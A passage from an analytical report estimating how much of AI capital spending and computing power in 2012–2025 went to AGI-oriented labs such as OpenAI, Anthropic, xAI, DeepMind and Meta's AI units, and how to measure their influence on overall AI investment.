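| 2024 | 115.2 | 217 | 53% |

The last column can be used to estimate an upper limit on AI's share of capex in the early years, but it doesn't measure that share, because Nvidia has many other customers, some of its data-centre products serve purposes besides AI, and Google designs its own chips. Even if the four companies had bought everything Nvidia sold to data centres in 2016, and spent the same amount again on the servers and buildings around the chips, the total would have been about 5 per cent of their capex. Including Google's own chips would raise that somewhat.

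Estimates of the four companies' AI capex in 2024 depend on how much of Nvidia's data-centre output they bought and how much of an AI data centre's cost is chips. If they bought half the output, about $58 billion, and chips make up half the cost, their AI capex was about $115 billion, or 53 per cent of their total capex. If they bought 40 per cent and chips make up 60 per cent of the cost, it was $77 billion, or 35 per cent. Either way, AI was a large part of the total by 2024, after being a small part for most of the period.

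In 2023 the four companies' capex fell by 7 per cent while Nvidia's data-centre revenue tripled. Amazon was spending less on warehouses just as companies began buying more AI chips. Using total capex to measure AI spending would therefore show a decline in the year the boom began.

Official statistics show that companies regard little of this spending as research. Companies that performed or funded R&D spent $910 billion on capital in the United States in 2023, according to NCSES's *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion*. Only $38 billion of it, or 4 per cent, bought assets for research. The whole information sector spent $7.8 billion on such assets, while the four hyperscalers' worldwide capex was $140 billion. Companies evidently treat most data centres as equipment for serving customers, although the same data centre can be used for both research and customer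 services.

Combining research capex with R&D expense for 2023 without double counting requires subtracting $27 billion of depreciation and adding $38 billion of new purchases. This raises total US business R&D by less than 2 per cent. The adjustment would be much larger for AI alone, because chips are expensive and most were new.

### Speech recognition and Google's first TPU

Financial accounts cannot show why a company bought its chips, but Google's engineers have explained why they designed their own, the tensor processing unit (TPU), which is built to do the multiplications and additions that neural networks require. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes the first version, which Google installed in its data centres in 2015.

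Google considered special hardware as early as 2006 but decided against it, because the few programs that would have benefited could run on spare capacity in its existing data centres at almost no cost. It reconsidered in 2013, when it projected that its data centres would have to double in size if people used voice search for three minutes a day and Google recognised their speech with deep neural networks. Doing this with conventional processors would have been very expensive.

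Google began an urgent project to build a chip for running trained neural networks, aiming for ten times the performance of a graphics chip at the same cost. The team designed, built and installed the chip, called the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), in 15 months. On Google's own workloads, it ran about 15 to 30 times as fast as the CPUs and graphics chips of the time.

Google used the chips as it had planned. In July 2016, two types of network that process text, speech and similar data accounted for 90 per cent of its deployed TPUs. The programs that Jouppi and colleagues tested included RankBrain, which helps to order search results, and part of Google's translation system. They also tested DeepMind's Go-playing program, AlphaGo, which used a third type of network. That type accounted for 5 per cent of the chips, including those used for image recognition.

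The projection is good evidence of commercial demand for AI hardware that did not depend on AGI. It dates from before Google bought DeepMind and concerns a product that millions of people were already using. However, the chip's designers wrote the account four years later and gave no costs, so it shows a motive for spending but not how much was spent as a result.

### Recommending posts at Meta

Meta's case is later and involves far more expensive chips. In *Mark Zuckerberg*, an April 2024 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, the host asked how Meta had known to order Nvidia's H100 processors in about 2022, when investors were punishing the company for its capital spending. Zuckerberg said Meta ordered them because of Reels, its short-video service.

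Facebook and Instagram had mostly ranked posts from people and pages that a user already followed. To compete with TikTok, Meta wanted to also recommend posts from accounts the user didn't follow. That increased the number of posts it might show each person from thousands to hundreds of millions, and the models that chose among them needed more graphics chips to train. Meta didn't have enough, and fell behind. Zuckerberg decided to order twice as many chips as Reels and the main feeds required, in case another, unforeseen need arose. At the time he expected that need to involve training large models, probably for recommending content.

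Meta's capex rose from $19 billion in 2021 to $31 billion in 2022, although the accounts don't show how much of the increase went to these chips. Executives tend to remember decisions that turned out well as foresight, but Zuckerberg's account of this one is more believable because it is unflattering. He says Meta ordered the chips because it was behind and didn't want to repeat the mistake.

Advertising gave Meta another reason to invest. In 2021 Apple began requiring apps to ask permission before tracking iPhone users, which deprived Meta of data it used to target adverts. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, argues that Meta overcame the loss with better recommendation systems and AI-assisted targeting. It contrasts Meta and Google, which used AI to improve existing products, with labs such as OpenAI, which do little besides AI. This supports the commercial explanation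 for Meta's spending in general, but Zuckerberg's account of the chip order mentions only recommendations.

### From product chips to general models

Both companies later developed general-purpose AI on hardware that they had first wanted for their products. Google did this mainly by building on the design of its first TPU, which it had funded to support voice search. That chip could not train networks, and Google bought graphics chips for that purpose. Later TPUs could, and they became central to Google's general models. Google trained its language models BERT and PaLM on them. On a smaller scale, Google also reused the chips themselves, running AlphaGo on hardware it had built for commercial services.

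Meta probably moved some of its graphics chips from Reels and the feeds to Llama, its general-purpose language model. Zuckerberg calls the doubled order a very good decision in retrospect, and says that by April 2024 Meta's graphics chips were fully occupied with training the largest version of Llama 3. He implies, but doesn't say directly, that some of the earlier purchase went to Llama. Much of the fleet, however, was still training and running the models behind Reels and the feeds.

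Suppose Meta bought 100 chips, needed only 50 for Reels and its feeds, and used the other 50 for Llama in 2024. An analyst who classifies chips by why Meta bought them would assign none to AGI, while one who classifies them by use would assign half, because Meta adopted general intelligence as its goal in January 2024. The reason for buying matters more for the claim about AGI narratives, since a story about AGI can't have caused a purchase that Meta made to catch up with TikTok.

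The later use of the chips still matters. The spare chips made general models cheaper to start, but Meta still had to decide to build them and then to buy more chips. Zuckerberg says Meta created its generative AI group after ChatGPT and image generators appeared, and thought at first that its products might not need AGI. Work on customer service and assistants persuaded the company that they did, because a chatbot that reasons badly would lose to a competitor's that reasons well. He says Meta concluded, "We've got to solve general intelligence," and then raised its investment. His reasons were commercial, but ChatGPT, an AGI lab's product, had helped prompt them.

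### How much the databases miss

The survey and McKinsey suggest that investment databases missed between $6 billion and $27 billion of internal AI spending in 2016. The databases recorded about $16 billion of private investment that year, so they could have missed more than they recorded.

The survey gives a firmer minimum for later years. From 2020 to 2023 it recorded $151 billion of spending on AI research in the United States. Some of that was money start-ups had raised from investors, which the databases had already counted. If companies with at least 10,000 employees did two thirds of the research in every year, as they did in 2022, they spent about $101 billion. That equals 23 per cent of worldwide private AI investment over the same four years. Adding it to the denominator would reduce the narrow count's share by almost a fifth, even without counting foreign research or data centres.

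The range for 2024 is much wider. Two thirds of the 2023 survey total is $43 billion, which is probably too low for 2024. SSTI's *Useful Stats* reports that total US business R&D rose again that year, to $765 billion, and AI research had been growing faster than the total. Adding the higher estimate of AI capex, $115 billion, brings the missing amount to $158 billion. The two figures overlap somewhat, because part of the research figure is depreciation on chips.

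| | 2016 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Private investment | About $16 billion | $150.8 billion |
| Internal spending missed | $6–27 billion | $43–158 billion |
| Narrow count's share of private investment | 0.09% | 18% |
| Share after adding internal spending | 0.03–0.06% | 9–14% |

The lower end for 2024 is probably too low. Part of the hyperscalers' capital spending bought chips that OpenAI and Anthropic rented, so the $158 billion includes some equipment that the labs helped pay for. Removing that equipment from the denominator would raise the narrow share above 9 per cent.

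The middle count also includes Google's and Meta's AGI units in the numerator, so adding internal spending raises the share if those units account for more than 18 per cent of the spending added, and lowers it if they account for less. The next table shows the result for 2024 under two hypothetical proportions.

| Internal spending added | AGI units account for 10% of it | AGI units account for 50% of it |
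|---|---|---|
| $43 billion | 16% | 25% |
| $158 billion | 14% | 34% |

No company publishes the proportion. If half of Alphabet's $9.2 billion of unallocated costs in 2023 went to shared AI research, that would equal about a tenth of the $43 billion. Meta's and Amazon's units would add to that, as would the chips all three companies used, which are the largest unknown.

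## Computing power: who owned the chips and who used them

Company accounts do not show how many of Google's and Meta's chips serve their AGI units, but estimates of computing power come closer to showing this. Three Epoch AI datasets, *AI Chip Sales*, *AI Chip Owners* and *AI Chip Users* (2026), track AI chips from the manufacturer to the owner and then to the developer that uses them. If Nvidia sells a chip to Microsoft and OpenAI rents it, the chip appears under Nvidia in the first dataset, Microsoft in the second and OpenAI in the third.

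Only the third dataset can give the AGI labs' share of computing power, but its estimates for Google and Meta depend on the other two datasets. "Use" means that a developer has working chips available for research, training or answering customers' requests, so a rented chip that sits idle for a weekend still counts.

### From revenue to chips sold

Nvidia publishes its revenue every quarter but rarely says how many chips it sold, so Epoch AI estimates the number from the revenue. It splits Nvidia's revenue from computing hardware, excluding networking equipment, among chip models using executives' comments to investors, then divides each model's revenue by an estimated average price. If Nvidia earned $14 billion from H100s in a quarter and charged about $28,000 for each, it sold about 500,000 of them.

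Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had sold 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding China. The model's estimates are 4.3 million Hopper chips, about 8 per cent higher than Huang's figure, and 2.54 million Blackwell chips, about 15 per cent lower.

The figures for other manufacturers are less reliable. Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates Google's total payments to Broadcom and divides them by a price per chip based on production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. The estimates for Amazon's Trainium chips are the most uncertain. In March 2026, Epoch cut its estimate for one model, Trainium2, from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed new figures.

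The next step is to convert every chip into H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI divides the number of low-precision operations a chip can perform each second by the H100's 1,979 trillion. The conversion matters because chips differ greatly in speed. In the last quarter of 2024, according to Epoch, Nvidia sold about 681,000 Hopper chips, 201,000 Blackwell chips and 325,000 H20s, a model it had weakened to comply with US limits on exports to China. The Blackwell chips were worth 508,000 H100e and the H20s only 49,000, so H20s made up 27 per cent of the chips but 4 per cent of the computing power. These figures are based on theoretical speeds, and real performance also depends on memory, networking and software.

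The sales data begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google (apart from a few weeks of late 2022) and 2024 for AMD, Amazon and Huawei. Adding up the quarterly medians gives 1.57 million H100e sold by the end of 2023 and 6.88 million by the end of 2024. An older Epoch AI series, which covers only Nvidia but starts in 2017, implies that up to about 300,000 H100e were in place by the end of 2021. Including them would raise the 2023 total by 19 per cent and the 2024 total by 4 per cent, so shares calculated for 2023 are much less reliable than those for 2024. Cutting the 2024 figures in proportion to the Trainium2 revision would lower that year's total by about 2 per cent.

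A chip that Nvidia has sold may not be running yet, because someone must first build it into a server, ship it and connect it. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in 2025 that installation took about three months. A simple way to allow for this delay is to count only chips sold at least one or two quarters earlier as working. The choice of lag has a large effect because sales were growing so quickly. According to Epoch AI, new capacity added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since.

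| End of year | Sold (million H100e) | Operating, if installation takes one quarter | Operating, if it takes two quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.57 | 1.04 | 0.64 |
| 2024 | 6.88 | 4.98 | 3.62 |
| 2025 | About 20 | About 16 | About 12 |

### Who owned them

Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are simple to assign to owners because each company kept the chips it designed. Nvidia's customers are harder to identify, partly because many chips pass through companies that assemble servers. Nvidia has said that large cloud companies provided about half of its data-centre revenue, and Epoch AI combines this with financial analysts' estimates for each company. The resulting shares for 2024 are 21 per cent for Microsoft, 11 per cent for Meta and 8 per cent each for Amazon and Google.

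Capital spending provides a rough check on those percentages. If they are right, Nvidia products made up about 30 per cent of Microsoft's and Meta's capital spending in 2024. That is plausible, since the companies also had to pay for buildings, power equipment and ordinary servers.

Epoch AI calculates that the five largest hyperscalers, including Oracle, owned 63 per cent of the world's AI computing power in early 2024 and 71 per cent by the end of 2025. These figures are a poor guide to how much computing power AGI-oriented labs used. OpenAI and Anthropic owned almost none of the chips they used, so a share based on ownership would leave them out. Crediting all of Google's and Meta's chips to their AGI units would overstate those units' share. Among the independent labs, only xAI owned most of the computing power it used.

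### Estimating use at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

The evidence is best for OpenAI, which has disclosed that the data centres it uses had an electrical capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to estimate the number of chips from this capacity. OpenAI relied almost entirely on Nvidia, so Epoch assumes that the capacity OpenAI added each year contained the same mix of chip models that Nvidia had recently been selling. It then divides the power for each model by the power one chip needs, including the chip's share of the server and other computing equipment.

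A rough calculation comes close to Epoch's 2024 figure of 386,000 H100e for OpenAI. OpenAI added 0.4 gigawatts that year, when the H100 family dominated Nvidia's sales. Each H100 needs about 1,450 watts with its surrounding equipment, so 0.4 gigawatts could run about 275,000 of them. Adding the 103,000 H100e that OpenAI already had gives 378,000.

| End of year | Disclosed power | Estimated use |
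|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 H100e |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 H100e |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.74 million H100e |

These estimates, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), grow faster than the power because newer chips do more work per watt. They are imprecise because OpenAI rounded its power figures to the nearest 0.1 gigawatts, so "0.2" could mean anything from 0.15 to 0.25. OpenAI also did not say whether the figures include cooling and other overheads.

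Epoch uses a Monte Carlo simulation to handle several uncertain inputs at once. A computer picks a random value for each input from its plausible range, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. The published estimate is the middle result, and the uncertainty range covers the central 90 per cent of results. For OpenAI at the end of 2024, that range is 276,000 to 485,000 H100e.

A second method uses OpenAI's reported cloud bill and the hourly price of renting a chip. It gives 506,000 H100e for the end of 2024, about 30 per cent more than the power method, but almost the same result for the end of 2025. Epoch prefers the power method because the second method requires converting a yearly bill into a rate of spending on one particular day.

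The main evidence for Anthropic's computing power in 2024 is its cloud bill. Its reported bills for 2024 and 2025 imply that it was spending at a rate of about $3.6 billion a year at the end of 2024. At $1.95 an hour, one H100e costs about $17,000 a year, so that rate would pay for 209,000 of them.

xAI's computing is easier to count because nearly all of it was at one site, Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee. The first 100,000 Hopper chips were running by September 2024, and the second 100,000 by about February 2025. Epoch assumes that about two thirds of the second batch was working at the end of December and adds some 34,000 H100e at other sites, for a total of 203,000.

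Some computing is hard to assign to a single company. When a business used OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, Microsoft supplied the chips and OpenAI received part of the revenue. Epoch leaves those chips out of OpenAI's total but counts the equivalent chips for Anthropic, because Anthropic pays for them. Treating the two labs alike could change the estimate for either lab by 10 to 25 per cent.

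### Dividing Google's and Meta's chips

The number of chips Google and Meta owned is fairly well known, but the companies haven't published how many went to their AGI units.

Google uses its chips in three ways. Google DeepMind trains and runs general models such as Gemini. Google Cloud rents chips to outside customers, including Anthropic. The rest run Google's own products, such as advertising, search, translation and maps. Alphabet's finance chief said that about half of the company's machine-learning computing in 2025 went to Google Cloud. That figure is not enough to determine DeepMind's share, because Cloud also sells access to Gemini.

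Epoch estimates that DeepMind's models used 35 per cent of the Cloud half and 57 per cent of the internal half, which averages to 46 per cent of the total. Both figures are educated guesses. Epoch thinks the Cloud figure is probably below half because Google sold less AI to businesses than OpenAI or Anthropic did. The internal figure is based partly on Alphabet's spending on shared AI research and partly on a SemiAnalysis estimate that DeepMind's training and research took roughly 40 per cent of all Google's computing. That estimate is hard to reconcile with Alphabet's statement, because if 40 per cent went to DeepMind and 50 per cent to Cloud, only 10 per cent would remain for running Gemini for consumers and for every other Google product.

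Google gave no split for 2024, and Epoch extends the 2025 result backwards with a wider range. It starts with the 1.36 million H100e that Google owned, assumes 71 per cent were installed, and assigns 44 per cent of those to DeepMind. This gives 420,000 H100e, but the share assigned to DeepMind could be from 25 to 76 per cent, and Epoch calls this "a fairly unprincipled guess".

Meta had no cloud business, so its AI chips served either general models or the recommenders that select posts and adverts. In early 2025 Meta said that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business rather than generative AI. Recommenders could still have received less than half of the AI spending, because the core business's share may have included things other than AI. Suppose that 70 per cent of capital spending was for AI, and that the core business received 51 per cent of the total, including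 the 30 per cent that was not for AI. Recommenders would then have received the other 21 per cent, which is 30 per cent of the AI spending, leaving 70 per cent of it for generative AI.

Better evidence comes from a cluster of 100,000 H100s that Meta built in late 2024 to train its general models. Epoch estimates that Meta had the equivalent of 500,000 to 800,000 H100s in total, so this cluster alone would be 13 to 20 per cent of the company's computing power. There is little evidence for an upper limit on the share used for general models, beyond the fact that recommenders were profitable and growing. Epoch estimates that share at 45 per cent at the end of 2024, or the equivalent of 248,000 H100s, with a range of 25 to 81 per cent.

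The same calculation leaves about 314,000 H100e for Meta's recommenders. On the central estimate, Meta therefore had about 50 per cent more computing power for choosing posts and adverts on Facebook and Instagram than Anthropic had in total. Anthropic had more if general models had more than about 63 per cent of Meta's chips, which is well within the range.

### The labs' share in 2023 and 2024

The five estimates for the end of 2024 add up to about 1.47 million H100e.

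| Developer | Use at the end of 2024 (H100e) | 90 per cent range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 214,000–775,000 | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 276,000–485,000 | Disclosed power |
| Meta's AI units | 248,000 | 124,000–480,000 | Meta's chips and a guess at the units' share |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 145,000–298,000 | Reported cloud bills |
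| xAI | 203,000 | 171,000–237,000 | Known data centres |

If chips take one quarter to install, the five developers used 29 per cent of the 4.98 million H100e in operation. This is close to the middle count, though it leaves out smaller AGI units such as Amazon's. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which make up most of the narrow count, used 798,000 H100e, or 16 per cent.

| Stock at the end of 2024 | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | All five developers |
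|---|---|---|
| 6.88 million sold | 12% | 21% |
| 4.98 million operating | 16% | 29% |
| 3.62 million operating | 22% | 35–40% |

The first row understates the labs' share of working computers, because it compares chips the labs were using with chips that might not have been installed yet. In the last row, 1.47 million is 40 per cent of 3.62 million. But if every company needed two quarters to install its chips, Google and Meta would also have had fewer running. Adjusting their figures for this lowers the sum to about 1.28 million and the share to 35 per cent.

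The low ends of the five developers' ranges add up to 0.93 million H100e and the high ends to 2.28 million, or 19 to 46 per cent of the world total of 4.98 million. This is wider than a true 90 per cent range, because all five estimates are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors were independent, the range would be roughly 24 to 39 per cent. The real range is somewhat wider than that, because the Google and Meta figures share assumptions about Nvidia's sales and installation times. These ranges do not include uncertainty about the world total.

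*Compute Forecast* (Dean 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, gives a reasonably close estimate. It puts the world stock at 8.5 million H100e at the end of 2024 and assigns 5 per cent of it to OpenAI, 4 per cent to Anthropic and 2 per cent to xAI. Google and Meta owned 21 and 13 per cent, and Dean assumes that about 30 per cent of their chips went to developing AGI, which adds another 10 points. The total of 21 per cent matches the share of chips sold in the table. Part of the agreement is luck, since Dean assumes more computing for OpenAI and Anthropic but a smaller AGI share at Google and Meta, and these differences offset each other. The two estimates also draw on some of the same analysts' figures.

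OpenAI's 103,000 H100e is the only estimate for the end of 2023 that rests on a developer's own disclosure. It equals 10 per cent of the 1.04 million H100e in operation, compared with 8 per cent a year later. The apparent fall probably reflects missing data, because the 2023 total omits chips that Nvidia sold before 2022. Adding the full 300,000 H100e for those chips to both years' totals gives shares of 8 and 7 per cent, so OpenAI's computing power seems to have grown about as fast as everyone else's in 2024.

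Estimates for the other developers are rough because they are projected back from later evidence. Anthropic's cloud bills for 2023 and 2024 suggest it had about 40,000 H100e at the end of 2023. If Google and Meta bought the same shares of Nvidia's chips as they did in 2024, and divided their chips in the same way, DeepMind had about 80,000 and Meta's AI units about 40,000. xAI was less than a year old and can hardly have changed the total. That total is around 265,000 H100e, or about a quarter of the operating stock, with a plausible range of 17 to 38 per cent.

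Even that range may be too narrow. Dean estimates the world stock at the end of 2023 at 4 million H100e, more than twice the number of chips in the sales data. If Dean is right, OpenAI's share was below 3 per cent. The missing early chips explain some, but not most, of the difference. The 2023 share supports little beyond the conclusion that the labs used a minority of AI computing.

DeepSeek and other Chinese developers of general models used some of the chips outside the five developers, as did Microsoft, Amazon, smaller model companies and universities, so not all of those chips were used for applied machine learning. Dean estimates that AGI development in China used about 3 per cent of the world's stock. The labs' own totals also include inference. OpenAI used about half of its computing in 2025 to serve customers, and a smaller share in 2024.

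### The same calculation for the end of 2025

Although 2025 falls outside the period, it is a useful check because more companies had disclosed figures by then. The five medians are 1.74 million H100e for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs (the new name for Meta's AI units) and 0.62 million for xAI. They add up to about 6.1 million.

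That is 31 per cent of the 20 million H100e sold, 38 per cent of the 16 million in operation, or 51 per cent of the 12 million that would be in operation if installation took two quarters. As with 2024, the last figure is too high, because a longer delay would also reduce the number of chips running at Google and Meta. Correcting for this lowers it to about 47 per cent.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reached a similar result four months before the detailed estimates came out. It estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30 per cent of the world's operating chips and the Google and Meta units about 15 per cent, and concluded that the five together probably used less than half. The 38 per cent calculated from the later medians falls within the combined range of 35 to 45 per cent. This agreement shows that adding medians and dividing by a delayed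 chip stock gives sensible results, but it can't confirm the guesses about Google and Meta, because both estimates rely on them.

OpenAI's own evidence is more consistent, with the power and spending methods differing by only 6 per cent for the end of 2025. Anthropic's figures are harder to reconcile. In a memo to investors, OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had about three quarters as much power as OpenAI at the end of 2025, but Anthropic's cloud bill for the year was only about 42 per cent as large. Anthropic may have added most of its chips late in the year, or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips than OpenAI paid for Nvidia's. OpenAI may also have misjudged Anthropic's capacity.

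On these figures, the five developers' share rose from about 29 to 38 per cent within a year. Applying a 2025 share to 2024 would therefore overstate the labs' share that year, and applying it to the years before ChatGPT would be badly wrong.

### Training runs from 2012 to 2021

No comparable data on ownership or use exist for the first ten years of the period. The available records cover individual training runs, because researchers often published a model's size and how they trained it. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, a word or piece of a word, in the training text. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 315 billion trillion operations.

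The table lists some prominent runs. The figures come from the developers' papers and OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AI and Compute*, or were calculated from the sizes the developers reported. The figures for AlphaGo Zero and Google's translation system are approximate.

| Year | System and purpose | Developer | Operations (billion trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet, image recognition | University of Toronto | 0.0005 |
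| 2013 | DQN, Atari games | DeepMind | 0.000002 |
| 2014 | VGG, image recognition | University of Oxford | 0.01 |
| 2016 | Neural machine translation | Google Brain | 7 |
| 2017 | AlphaGo Zero, the game of Go | DeepMind | 200 |
| 2018 | BERT, language | Google | 0.5 |
| 2019 | RoBERTa, language | Facebook and the University of Washington | 4 |
| 2019 | T5, language | Google | 33 |
| 2020 | GPT-3, language | OpenAI | 314 |
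| 2021 | Gopher, language | DeepMind | 630 |
| 2021 | Megatron-Turing, language | Microsoft and Nvidia | 860 |

AGI labs did not lead in computing power at first. While DeepMind was still independent, its best-known system used about one two-hundredth of the computing that a university group had used for AlexNet a year earlier. An Oxford group trained VGG on four graphics chips, which a university could easily afford. By 2016, training a commercial product, Google's translation system, took hundreds of times as much computing as VGG, and universities could no longer compete for the largest runs.

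The AGI labs then moved ahead. AlphaGo Zero used roughly 30 times as much computing as the translation system. GPT-3 used nearly ten times as much as T5, Google's largest language model in the table, and more than 70 times as much as Facebook's RoBERTa. DeepMind and OpenAI account for about 92 per cent of the operations in the table through 2020.

That figure is not a reliable measure of AGI's share of computing, because it depends on which training runs are in the list. With Gopher included, the two labs' share for 2012–2021 is 96 per cent. Adding Megatron-Turing, which two large companies trained without an AGI mission, reduces it to 56 per cent.

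Comparing record training runs also favours AGI labs. A lab that wants to show what a larger model can do puts a great deal of computing into one run and publishes the result, whereas an advertising company may train thousands of smaller models, retrain them as its users' habits change, and publish none of the details. Lists of training runs omit the computing used to run models after training, which is the work Google built its first TPU to do. A translation system must run again for every sentence, and a recommender for every post.

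Nvidia's data-centre chips had a total speed of about 66 million trillion operations a second in early 2020, according to the older Epoch AI series. Chips rarely reach their full speed in practice. Running together at a third of full speed, they could have trained GPT-3 in about four hours. Over a year, they could have performed more than 2,000 times as many operations as GPT-3 required.

Final training runs made up only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, so its total computing in 2020 was probably also far more than GPT-3's training used. Even if it was 20 times as much, it would have been less than 1 per cent of what Nvidia's chips could have done that year. Some of those chips ran weather or molecular simulations instead of AI, and excluding them would raise OpenAI's share. Including Google's TPUs would lower it. DeepMind's share can't be estimated this way,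 because it trained its largest systems on TPUs and Google did not say how many it had.

By 2020, AGI labs dominated the largest published experiments. At almost the same time, the largest independent lab probably used around 1 per cent of the available computing power, so the two measures differ by a factor of about a hundred.

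## Why a share of spending does not measure influence

Estimates of the AGI labs' share in 2024 range from about a tenth, measured by AI spending, to about a third, measured by computing power in use. Even an exact share would not measure how much AI spending depended on the labs or on the idea of AGI. Commercial funders might have paid for some of the labs' work without any thought of AGI, and other companies might have spent less on AI if no AGI lab had existed. That reduction could be larger than the labs' own budgets.

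### The dependent share

Let *s* be the AGI labs' share of all AI spending. Let *a* be the part of the labs' spending that would have happened anyway, without AGI labs or belief in AGI. Let *p* be the part of everyone else's AI spending that exists only because of AGI labs or belief in AGI. The share of all AI spending that depends on the labs or the belief is then:

(1 − *a*)*s* + *p*(1 − *s*)

The first term is dependent spending inside the labs, and the second is dependent spending everywhere else. The table applies the formula to made-up values.

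| Illustration | *s* | *a* | *p* | Dependent, inside labs | Dependent, elsewhere | Dependent share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large labs, half replaceable, no effect on others | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 12.5% | 0% | 12.5% |
| Large labs, irreplaceable, strong effect on others | 0.25 | 0 | 0.3 | 25% | 22.5% | 47.5% |
| Small lab, irreplaceable, some effect on others | 0.02 | 0 | 0.1 | 2% | 9.8% | 11.8% |

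When labs do a quarter of all spending (*s* = 0.25), the share that depends on them can be an eighth or nearly half. A lab with 2 per cent of spending can matter almost as much as labs with 25 per cent, because more than four fifths of the spending that depends on it happens in other companies. The dependent share for labs with 25 per cent can also be as small as 2.5 per cent, if other funders would have supplied nine tenths of the money and nobody else would have changed their plans.

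The labs' share of spending is an upper limit on their influence only when *p* is zero. The smaller the labs are, the more the answer depends on *p*. With *s* at 0.25, raising *p* by 0.1 adds 7.5 percentage points to the dependent share, while raising *a* by 0.1 removes 2.5. With *s* at 0.02, the same changes add 9.8 points and remove 0.2. For the years when the labs were tiny, their own accounts are therefore almost no help in estimating their influence.

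Choosing between the narrow and middle counts changes *s* but shouldn't change the final answer. For example, out of every $100 of AI spending, independent labs might spend $10, AGI units inside large companies $15 and everyone else $75. If all of the independent labs' spending depends on AGI, along with $5 of the AGI units' spending and $7.50 of everyone else's, the total that depends on AGI is $22.50. Under the narrow count, *s* is 10 per cent, *a* is zero and *p* is about 14 per cent. Under the middle count, *s* is 25 per cent, *a* is 40 per cent and *p* is 10 per cent. Both give 22.5 per cent. An analyst who changes the count but keeps the old values of *a* and *p* will get a wrong answer.

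### Money that would have come anyway

The value of *a* depends mainly on replacement, meaning whether someone with no interest in AGI would have paid for similar work. Informed people can disagree widely about this, as they did about ChatGPT in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to manage a team at OpenAI, wrote the post about training language models on people's ratings of their answers. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He put the effect at something like $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more capable.

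Christiano replied that people had been underestimating language models and would soon have noticed anyway, probably when OpenAI released its next model, GPT-4. GPT-4 came out less than four months after ChatGPT. On this view, ChatGPT mostly made investment happen sooner, so its effect should be measured by how many dollars it moved and by how long.

The value of *a* then depends on the period. If a lab spends $1 billion in 2019 that other companies would otherwise have spent on the same work in 2022, *a* is 0 for 2019 alone but 1 for 2012–2024 as a whole, because the total is the same either way. A thirteen-year total can therefore hide an effect on timing, which may be most of the lab's influence. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano says that making things happen sooner is the main kind of effect anything has in science and engineering.

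Christiano's other objection was that estimates like Habryka's can't all be true. OpenAI's existence, Google's early caution, Microsoft's willingness to invest and the unexpected success of the Transformer could each be credited with shaping AI investment, and the effects credited to them would soon add up to far more than the actual investment. Christiano later conceded that the limit on their sum applies to variance, a measure of spread, rather than to the effects themselves. A hundred independent causes could each push a year's investment up or down by $10 billion and together produce typical swings of only $100 billion, because many of the pushes cancel out.

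Spending can also depend on more than one cause. If a project needs both an AGI lab and Nvidia's chips, removing either one removes all of its spending. So even if 47.5 per cent of spending depended on AGI labs, more than 52.5 per cent could depend on other causes.

Habryka and Christiano came closer to agreement once they used the same estimate of total AI investment. Habryka guessed that the total in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion, including internal spending at large companies, so another $10 billion would be an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano accepted that percentage and estimated that the increase would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he thought more of this money would go directly towards AGI. He also guessed, with "huge uncertainty", that a dollar spent on AI applications speeds up AGI a tenth as much as a dollar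 spent on AGI research. If that were right, labs with 25 per cent of the spending would account for about 77 per cent of its effect on when AGI arrives.

Replacing a technology can also cost much less than developing the original did. In *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline*, Google, Microsoft and their Chinese competitors eventually build models as large as GPT-4 for millions of dollars instead of a hundred million or more, apparently because they start later and use better hardware. If such a model cost $5 million instead of $100 million, commercial companies would have replaced the technology with 5 per cent of the original spending. The story is fiction, but it shows that the same money might not have been spent even if the technology would have arrived anyway.

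Views on replacement also depend on how much weight people give to cheaper computing. In *What just happened?*, Ngo (2026) quotes the journalist Karen Hao, who calls everything OpenAI did "the opposite of inevitable" and holds that the race to build enormous models could only have started there. In the formula, that would put *a* close to zero for such models. Ngo, who worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, harshly criticises the labs but thinks Hao goes too far by neglecting Moore's law, the long-running growth in the power of chips. As computing gets cheaper, more organisations can afford to try a large model, and one of them is likely to find that it works.

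Ngo also argues that people at AGI labs often made the opposite mistake, excusing their work by saying that someone else would do it if they didn't. According to Ngo, the most likely "someone else" to launch a product like ChatGPT was another group of safety-minded researchers who were giving the same excuse. Suppose two AGI labs are each ready to do $1 billion of work if the other does not. Removing either lab leaves total spending unchanged, so each looks fully replaceable, but removing both eliminates the spending. The claim about warnings is about a cause the labs may share, so *a* should include only replacements that don't depend on that cause.

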